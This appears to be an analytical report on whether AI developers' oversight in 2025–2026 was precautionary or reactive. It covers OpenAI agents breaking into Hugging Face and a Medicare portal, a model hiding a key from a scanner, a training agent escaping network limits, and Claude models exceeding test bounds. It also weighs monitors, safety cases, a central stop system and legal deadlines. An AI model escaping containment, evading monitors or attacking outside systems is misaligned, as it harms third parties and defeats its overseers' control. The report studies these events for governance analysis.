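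Between 5 and 8 July, OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials, blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the service that had crashed. These safeguards were a reasonable response to a faulty service, but they didn't match the danger, which was that the models were looking for ways out. The models soon found another one.

OpenAI also had a safeguard, monitoring, that it didn't apply to these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. A developer has a good reason to turn off some protections when testing for dangerous abilities, since a model that refuses to try will look harmless. This reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which doesn't change the model's abilities.

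OpenAI had recently seen persistent models get around restrictions, too. On 20 July, the day it traced the intrusion to its own agents, it published its account of the long-running model that had hidden a digital key from a scanner. By then the model had been back in limited use for several weeks under a new monitor. OpenAI had paused this model after staff noticed the danger and built a suitable safeguard for it, but tests of other models went on without monitoring.

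The safety framework didn't fill this gap. The research model was not intended for release, so only OpenAI's rules for Critical models could have required the company to contain it. OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before Astra.

After 20 July, OpenAI's response fit the risk explanation much more closely. It restricted work in its research clusters, paused some reinforcement learning, expanded its monitoring, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no monetary figure.

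Most of these measures address a specific cause of the incident. For example, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI now trains its models to stop and report when a task is impossible. It also trains them to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them, and it has put stronger barriers between its research systems and the internet.

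OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July because of its own alert, a day before it knew of the connection to Hugging Face and two days before the public did, so publicity can't explain its first steps. Publicity may have influenced the later, larger measures. OpenAI made its role public a day after discovering it, so we can't use the dates to separate concern about the danger from concern about its reputation.

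Astra also makes it harder to identify what caused the slowdown, because OpenAI cites both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons. The restrictions on research clusters came immediately after the break-in, before OpenAI's determination about Astra on 7 August. The monitoring requirement it added after that date applied only to Astra, so this part of the response clearly followed a test result.

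### The second pause

On 20 September, an agent in training, whose task was to search a stored copy of the web, got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, calls the August improvements insufficient because this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing them.

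The monitoring worked and flagged the agent within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), an automatic shutdown system should have stopped the run but failed. If the alert was serious enough for OpenAI's 30-minute limit to apply, staff took about five times as long as the rules allowed.

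OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. Before work could resume, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and do more red teaming. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, which counts from 20 September. The full pause was probably somewhat shorter, since OpenAI wrote that it had "subsequently decided" to pause the rest of the work.

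| | Pause after July | Pause after 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Harm outside OpenAI | Break-ins at Hugging Face and other services | Questions sent to a public chatbot |
| Work paused | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and some other research | All training, evaluation and use of tools for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks, with some work stopped for longer | Up to 11 days |
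| Time from the first sign to stopping the work | About eight weeks | About two and a half hours for the affected run |

The September escape did far less damage than the July break-in, yet OpenAI paused a wider range of work on its most capable models in September. If the company had responded only to the harm done, the September pause should have been narrower. It makes more sense as a response to the discovery that the barriers OpenAI had just strengthened still had a hole.

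OpenAI was also under much more scrutiny by then. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the United Nations Security Council in the week after the escape. The same week, the research organisation Transluce reported evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI stopped the affected run before any of this, but published its report and described the wider pause on 25 September, after the scrutiny had grown.

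By Kahn's count, OpenAI acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before 20 July, but it acknowledged none from after that date until late September. This suggests that the July and August measures helped. The evidence isn't strong, because much of the riskiest work was on hold for part of that time, and some of the earlier incidents had taken months to become public.

### Safety cases and containment rules

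OpenAI explained the second pause by pointing to its safety case, or structured safety argument, for the training run. The case rested on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. In the report quoted by IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI said the escape had exposed a gap in the network restrictions on which the case relied.

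The escape disproved the first assumption, but the second held. Without the first, OpenAI no longer had a valid argument for continuing, even though the agent had done little harm. The assumptions also didn't cover how quickly somebody would stop the run after an escape was detected. Detection prevents little harm unless the run is stopped soon afterwards, and in September this took hours.

Safety cases could make it much easier to judge whether a safeguard matches a danger. When a developer writes down its assumptions before a run, it also establishes which events should make it stop. If it publishes the case or lets an assessor read it, an outsider can then compare the event with the developer's response. On 28 September OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.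 It proposed that they cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misbehaviour.

OpenAI published the most complete set of rules, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. A detailed Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the model.

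During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think training a model to behave well is reliable enough yet. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, a change Campbell reported on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). Three layers of isolation separate the models from the internet, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through them. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the system pages security staff and stops the job automatically.

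Staff use is riskier in some ways, since the model can now reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before staff use begins, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. One of these tests replays records of past coding work to see what the model tends to do. After a public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious use across several accounts.

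Several of these rules correspond to particular failures. The July tests had no monitoring, and OpenAI now monitors everything its frontier models do in research and in staff use. In September, the run continued for hours after the alert. On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping jobs that cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. Control Room wouldn't by itself shorten the time staff spend deciding whether to give that order, but the automatic stop is meant to.

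These rules took effect after the failures they address, so they began as reactions. They can still work as precautions for later models. A good test of this will be whether a safety review ever delays a more capable model that hasn't yet caused an incident.

### Anthropic's incidents and its reasons for not pausing

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into real outside systems three times during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had connected them to the internet.

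Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. That search missed some transcripts, and in August, staff collecting material for METR found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding no other cases as serious.

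The wider search was a large oversight effort that clearly followed from an incident. But the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months because nobody had looked for it. OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted the original search, although the order of the dates doesn't prove this.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off so that the institute could measure the model's abilities.

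Even so, Anthropic didn't pause its training. On 19 August, soon after these disclosures, it argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The models that had misbehaved in tests lacked some of their usual safeguards, so safeguards on other systems might well prevent the same behaviour. But the argument is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI's position was the same before July, when its products had protections that its tests lacked.

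A better argument for Anthropic's decision is that a pause wouldn't have addressed the danger. OpenAI's models had broken out of the research systems OpenAI used for training and testing, so it had to secure those systems before using them again. Anthropic's four incidents happened in a partner's test environment, and stopping Anthropic's training would not have corrected the partner's mistake.

This covers only part of the problem, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in the system cards of earlier models, yet the tests still ran without a reliable check that they were cut off from the internet. This is the clearest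 evidence against the idea that Anthropic adds adequate safeguards whenever it finds a danger.

An outside review of Anthropic's August risk report offers limited help in judging the company's guardrails, because the reviewers relied solely on the report and couldn't test them (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

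### Late disclosure

Disclosure lets the people affected by an incident protect themselves, though it isn't a safeguard inside the company. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government didn't hear of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

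The roughly three months between the breach and the warning could include both the time OpenAI took to notice the breach and the time it took to tell the government. If OpenAI found the breach only while searching old records after July, its main failure was in monitoring, but if it knew in June, it left a government uninformed for months. Either way, the breach led to no visible safeguard in June, when one might have helped prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

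OpenAI told Hugging Face much sooner, by the day after it made the connection. But Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion and had strong reason to look for the culprit, so OpenAI would have gained little by waiting. The contrast suggests that disclosure can come faster when the victim has already gone public, though two cases can't establish this.

OpenAI has since adopted a policy that lets any employee propose an incident for publication, and it says it also searches for incidents itself. Its internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides when people disagree. OpenAI has also agreed with its four outside assessors, including Transluce, on rules for publication and disputes. These rules should make it harder to overlook an incident, but the company still makes the final decision in cases that only employees know about.

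### Precaution or reaction

The following table applies the test to each episode. Where the dates are approximate, it uses the most that the developers' accounts support.

| Episode | When the developer learned | When the safeguard took effect | Main cost | Match | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Danger forecast but unproven | At release, May 2025 | Extra computing power, some wrongly blocked questions | Close | Precaution |
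| ChatGPT agent | Danger forecast but unproven | At release, July 2025 | Limits on some biology requests | Close | Precaution |
| Claude Mythos Preview | During testing | At release, April 2026 | Lost sales | Close | Precaution against misuse, after a test result |
| OpenAI's long-running model | During staff use | Before staff use resumed, several weeks before 20 July 2026 | Paused access | Close, but for one model | Reaction |
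| Hugging Face break-in | Late May 2026 (some staff), 19–20 July (security leaders) | From 19 July | Two-week pause, longer delays to some work | Poor in early July, close later | Reaction |
| Astra's hacking ability | 7 August 2026, confirmed by 1 September | During August, before release | Delayed training, restricted functions | Close | Precaution against misuse, after a test result |
| Escape on 20 September | Within 15 minutes | After two and a half hours, then in stages until November | Pause of up to 11 days | Close | Reaction |
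| Anthropic's four incidents | July and August 2026, one dating from January | During August | Large transcript searches | Partial | Reaction |
| Medicare breach | By September 2026 | After July | Part of OpenAI's wider response | Unclear | Reaction |

We count five reactions and four precautions here. These counts mean little, because they depend on which episodes we include, and incidents attract more attention than precautions that worked. The type of danger is more informative. All four precautions were against customers misusing a model, and took effect by its release. All five reactions were to models misbehaving on their own, mostly in research or testing.

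One reason for this difference is that developers had thresholds and tests for misuse years before they had good ones for escapes, so they could anticipate misuse and prepare for it. In research, they mostly learned from failures, and the safeguards that would have helped were sometimes already in use elsewhere in the same company.

Commercial motives would produce part of the same pattern, since the precautions protected products and the gaps were in places customers never saw. But such motives don't easily explain OpenAI's actions after July 2026. It used computing power and research time to contain models it had no plans to sell, and it delayed work on models it did plan to sell.

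## Checking the timing against laws and government deadlines

Legal deadlines are easier to date than dangers because governments announce them in advance. If deadlines lead developers to invest in oversight, we should see several developers act shortly before the same date and do roughly what the government asked for.

The table lists the main government demands since 2023, some voluntary and some legal, and what developers did around each one.

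| Date | Government demand | What developers did around that time |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The White House obtains voluntary commitments on testing, security and public reporting | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework in September, and OpenAI a trial version in December |
| May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, companies promise to publish frameworks before a summit in Paris | Google DeepMind publishes a framework the same month, Magic in July and Naver during the year |
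| 10 February 2025 | The Seoul deadline | Seven developers publish their first frameworks between January and March |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | xAI replaces its draft framework with a final one |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Anthropic publishes a compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI publishes one on 28 May 2026 |
| June 2026 | The US government restricts two Anthropic models and asks OpenAI to stagger a release | Anthropic withdraws the models for 19 days, and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 until 9 July |
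| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | OpenAI publishes detailed safety rules on 18 November |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's and Illinois's laws take effect | Still to come |
| 2028 | Illinois begins to require independent audits | Still to come |

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models, protect the models' weights and report publicly on what the models could do. The commitments included no penalties and no process for checking compliance.

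In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

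Red teaming averaged 35%. Anthropic and OpenAI met all three of its indicators, and six companies met none. Model weight security scored lowest, at 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which has 0% for this commitment in the introduction and 100% in the results table.

These scores can't show that the commitments caused the conduct, because Wang and colleagues didn't measure what the companies did before making them. OpenAI had GPT-4 tested for months before its launch in March 2023, and Anthropic had described its red teaming in 2022. Both could have scored well on red teaming without the White House commitments. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

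Some companies also scored points without doing anything new. Watermarking, which helps people identify AI-generated content, had the highest average score, at 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or images met most of its indicators automatically. Low scores can be misleading too, since a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. The extra two months are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments.

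To estimate the effect of the commitments, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed. Suppose signatories improved from 40% to 53%, while the other companies improved from 35% to 46%. The signatories gained 13 points, but they might have gained 11 of these without the commitments, so the estimated effect would be two points.

### The Seoul deadline

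In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. This promise is easier to test because the companies committed to a specific document and deadline.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four frameworks by September 2024, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Naver's first version also dates from 2024. By March 2025, METR counted twelve, including new ones from Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and xAI, whose framework was only a draft, dated 10 February. So five frameworks appeared in the 16 months up to the end of 2024, and seven in the next three months. This fits the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which reports that companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025.

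These seven developers had models of very different capability, so they are unlikely to have all found a new danger through testing in the same few weeks. The deadline explains the timing much better, even though missing it carried no legal penalty. But it explains only when they published, and some may have been describing tests they already ran while others were promising tests they hadn't started.

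Ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework by March 2025, as had Magic and NVIDIA, two of the four companies that signed later. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Four original signatories (Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) and two later ones (01.AI and Minimax) had published nothing, and Stelling and colleagues later found that all six still had not.

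The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged the signatories more harshly. It concluded that ten of the sixteen had left at least part of the promise unfulfilled, and it gave none a grade above B-. Meta and xAI were among the ten even though both had published something, so a developer could publish around the deadline and still leave out part of what it had promised.

The promise was also flexible. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes the text, in which companies agreed to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". They could also withhold information if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.

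### What the EU and California require

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. Enforcement was due to start in August 2026. A developer can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must adopt a safety framework, send it to the EU's AI Office and reassess it at least every twelve months. When they update it, they must explain what changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The framework must cover cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

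The Code leaves developers to decide how dangerous a model must be before stronger safeguards apply, and what those safeguards are. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for companies to adapt, includes a threshold for models that can solve, half the time, hacking problems that take a typical expert eight hours. A developer could instead propose eighty hours if it could defend that choice as state of the art, the standard the Code sets for frameworks.

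California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, including when they use models internally. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. They can't make misleading statements about their compliance, and a violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

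JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. As with the EU's Code, they choose their own thresholds, tests and safeguards. The law requires developers to have a plan and follow it, but doesn't specify how much testing the plan should include.

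An early dispute illustrates the difficulty. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had left out safeguards its framework required for such a model, meant to stop the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

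OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that its wording was ambiguous. It also conceded that it had relied on indirect tests of such independence because it had no definitive one. California's attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

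SB 53 punishes developers for breaking their own rules, which makes precise rules riskier to write. Outsiders can check whether a company paused at a stated test score much more easily than whether it exercised good judgment. The law may therefore encourage vague rules, but it can't be the only cause, since Google DeepMind had already removed a number from one of its thresholds before the law took effect.

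### Documents written for the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and had issued four versions of it by July 2026. According to Zhu, Anthropic's promise in it to justify material changes within 30 days follows the law's wording almost exactly. The legal deadline clearly prompted this framework, but it was Anthropic's second. The company had already had its Responsible Scaling Policy for more than two years.

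OpenAI's timing fits less well. It published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect (OpenAI, 2026). In February, OpenAI had said it was confident that it complied with the law. It may have considered its Preparedness Framework sufficient at first and written the new document with EU enforcement in mind.

The February dispute suggests another possible motive. The Midas Project had argued that SB 53 made the promises in the Preparedness Framework legally binding. OpenAI has since designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. If courts accept this, breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may no longer break the law, unless OpenAI has also made misleading statements about it. A separate legal document can therefore protect a developer from legal enforcement of its more ambitious promises,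 whether or not the developer intended that.

The Frontier Governance Framework also gives some idea of how much the laws added to OpenAI's existing approach. Its second tier for biological weapons essentially reuses the High threshold from April 2025. For harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework no longer covered, OpenAI sets out no tiers, calls its approach "exploratory" and relies mainly on monitoring after release. It also says it "may" consult outside experts. OpenAI promised little that an outsider could check where the law required something different from its existing thresholds.

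A legal minimum can even lead a developer to weaken a promise. Microsoft cited its regulatory obligations when it went from promising to discuss improvements to its framework every six months to promising to do so every twelve. Twelve months is also the longest interval that the EU's Code allows between assessments.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. However, some of these frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. This roughly fits the legal explanation, which predicts that several developers would act around the same time and do little beyond what the law required. Although the frameworks became fuller, silent changes to them were no less common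 after January 2026.

Outsiders can't check the timing of developers' frameworks against the EU's deadline as well as they can against California's. Developers send their full frameworks to the AI Office and may publish only a summary, and OpenAI's document is partly meant to serve as one. The AI Office could compare the dates and contents of the versions it receives.

### Pressure on individual companies

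A deadline gives every developer the same notice. In June 2026, the US government instead put pressure on individual companies.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, cooperate with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

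Anthropic lost sales for 19 days, but not because it chose to invest in oversight, so the loss shouldn't count in its favour. What it agreed to afterwards could count if it led to more testing or monitoring. The reported terms don't show whether it did, because Anthropic was already looking for such risks.

Late that month, OpenAI announced that the government had asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 to allow time for safety evaluations. It began with a limited release and launched the model publicly on 9 July, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. Compliance was formally voluntary, and a presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its agreement is weak evidence of what it would have done if it had felt free to refuse.

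Both cases strongly suggest that a government can delay a release within days. Delaying a release does less to reduce dangers inside the company. On 11 July, two days after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved. The government had asked OpenAI to stagger the model's release, but that did nothing to contain the model during OpenAI's own tests.

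On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI published its most detailed safety rules so far, in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI had adopted many of the rules before the lawsuit, including its expanded monitoring, the ban on internet access during frontier training and Control Room. The lawsuit can't have been the reason for adopting these measures, despite what those dates suggest, but it may have influenced when OpenAI described them.

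Fear of a lawsuit could have influenced OpenAI long before one was filed, perhaps from the day in July when it discovered its role in the break-in, so the filing date isn't a good guide to when legal pressure began. Internal documents might settle this if the case makes them public, particularly any that record why managers approved each safeguard.

Lawsuits can also discourage disclosure, because a developer's account of an incident may help the people suing it. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). If it publishes fewer or vaguer accounts after that, outsiders will need to find out whether its agents are behaving better or its lawyers have become more cautious.

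### Oversight that no law required

Anthropic published its first framework more than two years before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published its trial version two years before. Neither had a legal duty to publish. Both had made commitments to the White House, but those didn't require capability thresholds or conditions for stopping development.

Governments were still interested in company policies at the time. The UK government was preparing its first AI safety summit for November 2023 and compiled a list of safety policies from seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. This may have encouraged the companies to publish their policies.

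Magic came closer to acting without any promise to a government. It had made no commitments to the White House and wasn't one of the sixteen companies that first signed the Seoul commitments, which it joined later. But it published its framework in July 2024, only two months after the Seoul summit, so it may have been following other companies or preparing to sign.

All twelve developers with frameworks eventually made the Seoul promise. Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek have neither made it nor published a framework. We'd expect this association if the promise led companies to publish, but also if companies willing to publish were more likely to promise.

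Companies' practices can also shape the law. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), the policy analyst Jessica Ji said the companies covered by SB 53 "are basically already doing these things". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that modest bills resembling industry practice became law, while the strictest made little progress. A close match between a law and a developer's practice is therefore weak evidence that the law caused the practice.

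In June 2026, OpenAI proposed writing the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into a federal framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI may not find the rules very burdensome, or it may prefer one national law to many different state laws.

Deadlines don't explain some of the most expensive oversight, which also went well beyond legal requirements. Anthropic added its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before the EU's duties began and before California had passed SB 53. In August 2026, OpenAI paused training and extended its monitoring to models it hadn't released, although its legal document covered internal use only "in some cases".

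However, developers might do voluntary work to discourage stricter laws. SB 53 is a milder successor to a bill that would have made developers liable for catastrophes. If this motive is important, voluntary work should increase when a strict bill looks likely to pass and decline after it fails. Comparing the dates of bills and new safeguards would be a first test, but changes in spending would be better evidence because publishing a promise costs a company much less than carrying it out.

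### What to expect in 2027 and 2028

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

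The requirement to publish a framework adds little to California's, so it probably won't change much. The 72-hour reporting limit is a better test. If the law has an effect, the time between discovering a serious incident and reporting it should fall at all the large developers around January 2027. If it falls at only one company, soon after an embarrassing incident, that company is more likely responding to the incident. To measure this, outsiders will need to know when each company discovered an incident as well as when it reported it.

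The audits allow the clearest prediction because they are expensive and few developers have had anything similar. They can also vary greatly in depth. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the first, which they consider the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and assess the risks of the whole organisation. The top two levels aren't feasible yet.

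If legal deadlines are the main reason developers commission audits, we should expect most developers to commission their first full audits in late 2027 or in 2028. Those audits should cover little more than Illinois requires, and smaller developers that the law exempts should rarely commission them. If measured hazard is the main reason, we should expect companies that have had serious incidents to commission audits sooner and to concentrate them on what went wrong.

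In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to on-site assessments by four organisations, four months after the break-in and more than a year before Illinois will require audits. This timing favours the second prediction. But Illinois's governor signed the audit law in July, the same month as the break-in, so OpenAI may also have been preparing for the law. Developers without a recent serious incident will provide better evidence. The law is probably their reason for agreeing to assessments if they wait until just before audits become compulsory, but probably not if they agree much earlier.

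## Checking the timing against revenue, customers and funding rounds

A legal deadline is the same for every company it covers, but commercial growth differs between companies and from one quarter to the next. Anthropic is the most useful company to study here because it has grown extremely fast and, on 26 October 2026, published a prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public in the United States.

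Growth could increase oversight in three ways, even before revenue arrives. Business customers may refuse to buy from a developer that doesn't test and monitor its models. Investors and the banks that sell a developer's shares may examine its safeguards before the sale. A developer with more customers also has more to lose from a failure.

Each commercial pressure should produce a different kind of oversight. Customers care most about harm to themselves, such as an agent deleting their files, so their demand should lead to tests of reliability and privacy but little work on biological weapons risks. Investors' scrutiny should lead to policies and disclosures shortly before a sale of shares. Fear of costly failures should lead to monitoring that grows with use.

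### Anthropic's growth and what it spends

*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times the $1.16 billion of the same period of 2025. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. Together these figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

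The company still made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, most of which was an accounting adjustment reflecting Anthropic's rising value. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion on staff, and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships.

These categories don't separate oversight from other work, but we can put a rough upper limit on spending on computing power for safety research. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for research and development. If that share had held throughout the first half and all the computing money had gone to research, safety work would have used about $540 million of it. The true figure must be lower, because much of the computing served customers. So Anthropic probably spent at least six times as much on sales, marketing and partnerships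 as on computing power for safety research. This comparison leaves out safety staff and the monitoring of customers, and it doesn't show what caused the spending.

Anthropic added stronger but expensive protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, during a half-year when it had an operating loss of $2.14 billion. It can't have paid for them with money from its later growth, although it may already have expected that growth.

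### What business customers ask for

The best evidence of customer demand for oversight would be contracts that require particular tests or monitoring, and sales that a developer lost because it couldn't provide them. If that demand exists, customers should also leave after a serious incident.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability". An Anthropic information sheet for business customers also presents its safety research as a way to keep AI reliable for them. The company clearly thinks safety helps its sales, or at least doesn't hurt them. But reliability is only part of safety, and a customer who wants dependable software may not care whether the developer tests its models for dangerous biological capabilities.

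By contrast, his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes in the company's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) that building AI safely isn't "a niche concern or a competitive differentiator". She may mean that every developer should do it, not that customers ignore it. The software agency NineTwoThree claims on its blog that Anthropic's original promise to pause development gave buyers something concrete to point to when they compared suppliers. The agency offers no data, and Anthropic's revenue grew fastest after the company loosened that promise.

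The summer of 2026 is a rough test of whether customers punish failures. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September. Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, and much of its revenue came without long-term commitments, as Franzen reports, so unhappy customers could have left quickly.

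Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to customers' dislike of some of its models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic did worse than OpenAI. If incidents had been driving customers away, OpenAI should have lost more business. This evidence is weak, because a good new product can hide the damage from a scandal, but it doesn't support the idea that developers quickly lose business when their oversight fails.

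Customers may even want less oversight. Mowshowitz lists data retention problems with the model Claude Fable among Anthropic's difficulties that quarter. Developers often keep usage records so they can check for misuse, but many businesses want their suppliers to delete such data. If that conflict caused the problems with Fable, customer demand was working against monitoring. Mills (2026) says in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that some buyers also consider open-weight models, which they can download and run themselves, a safer choice. The developer of such a model can't monitor what those buyers do with it.

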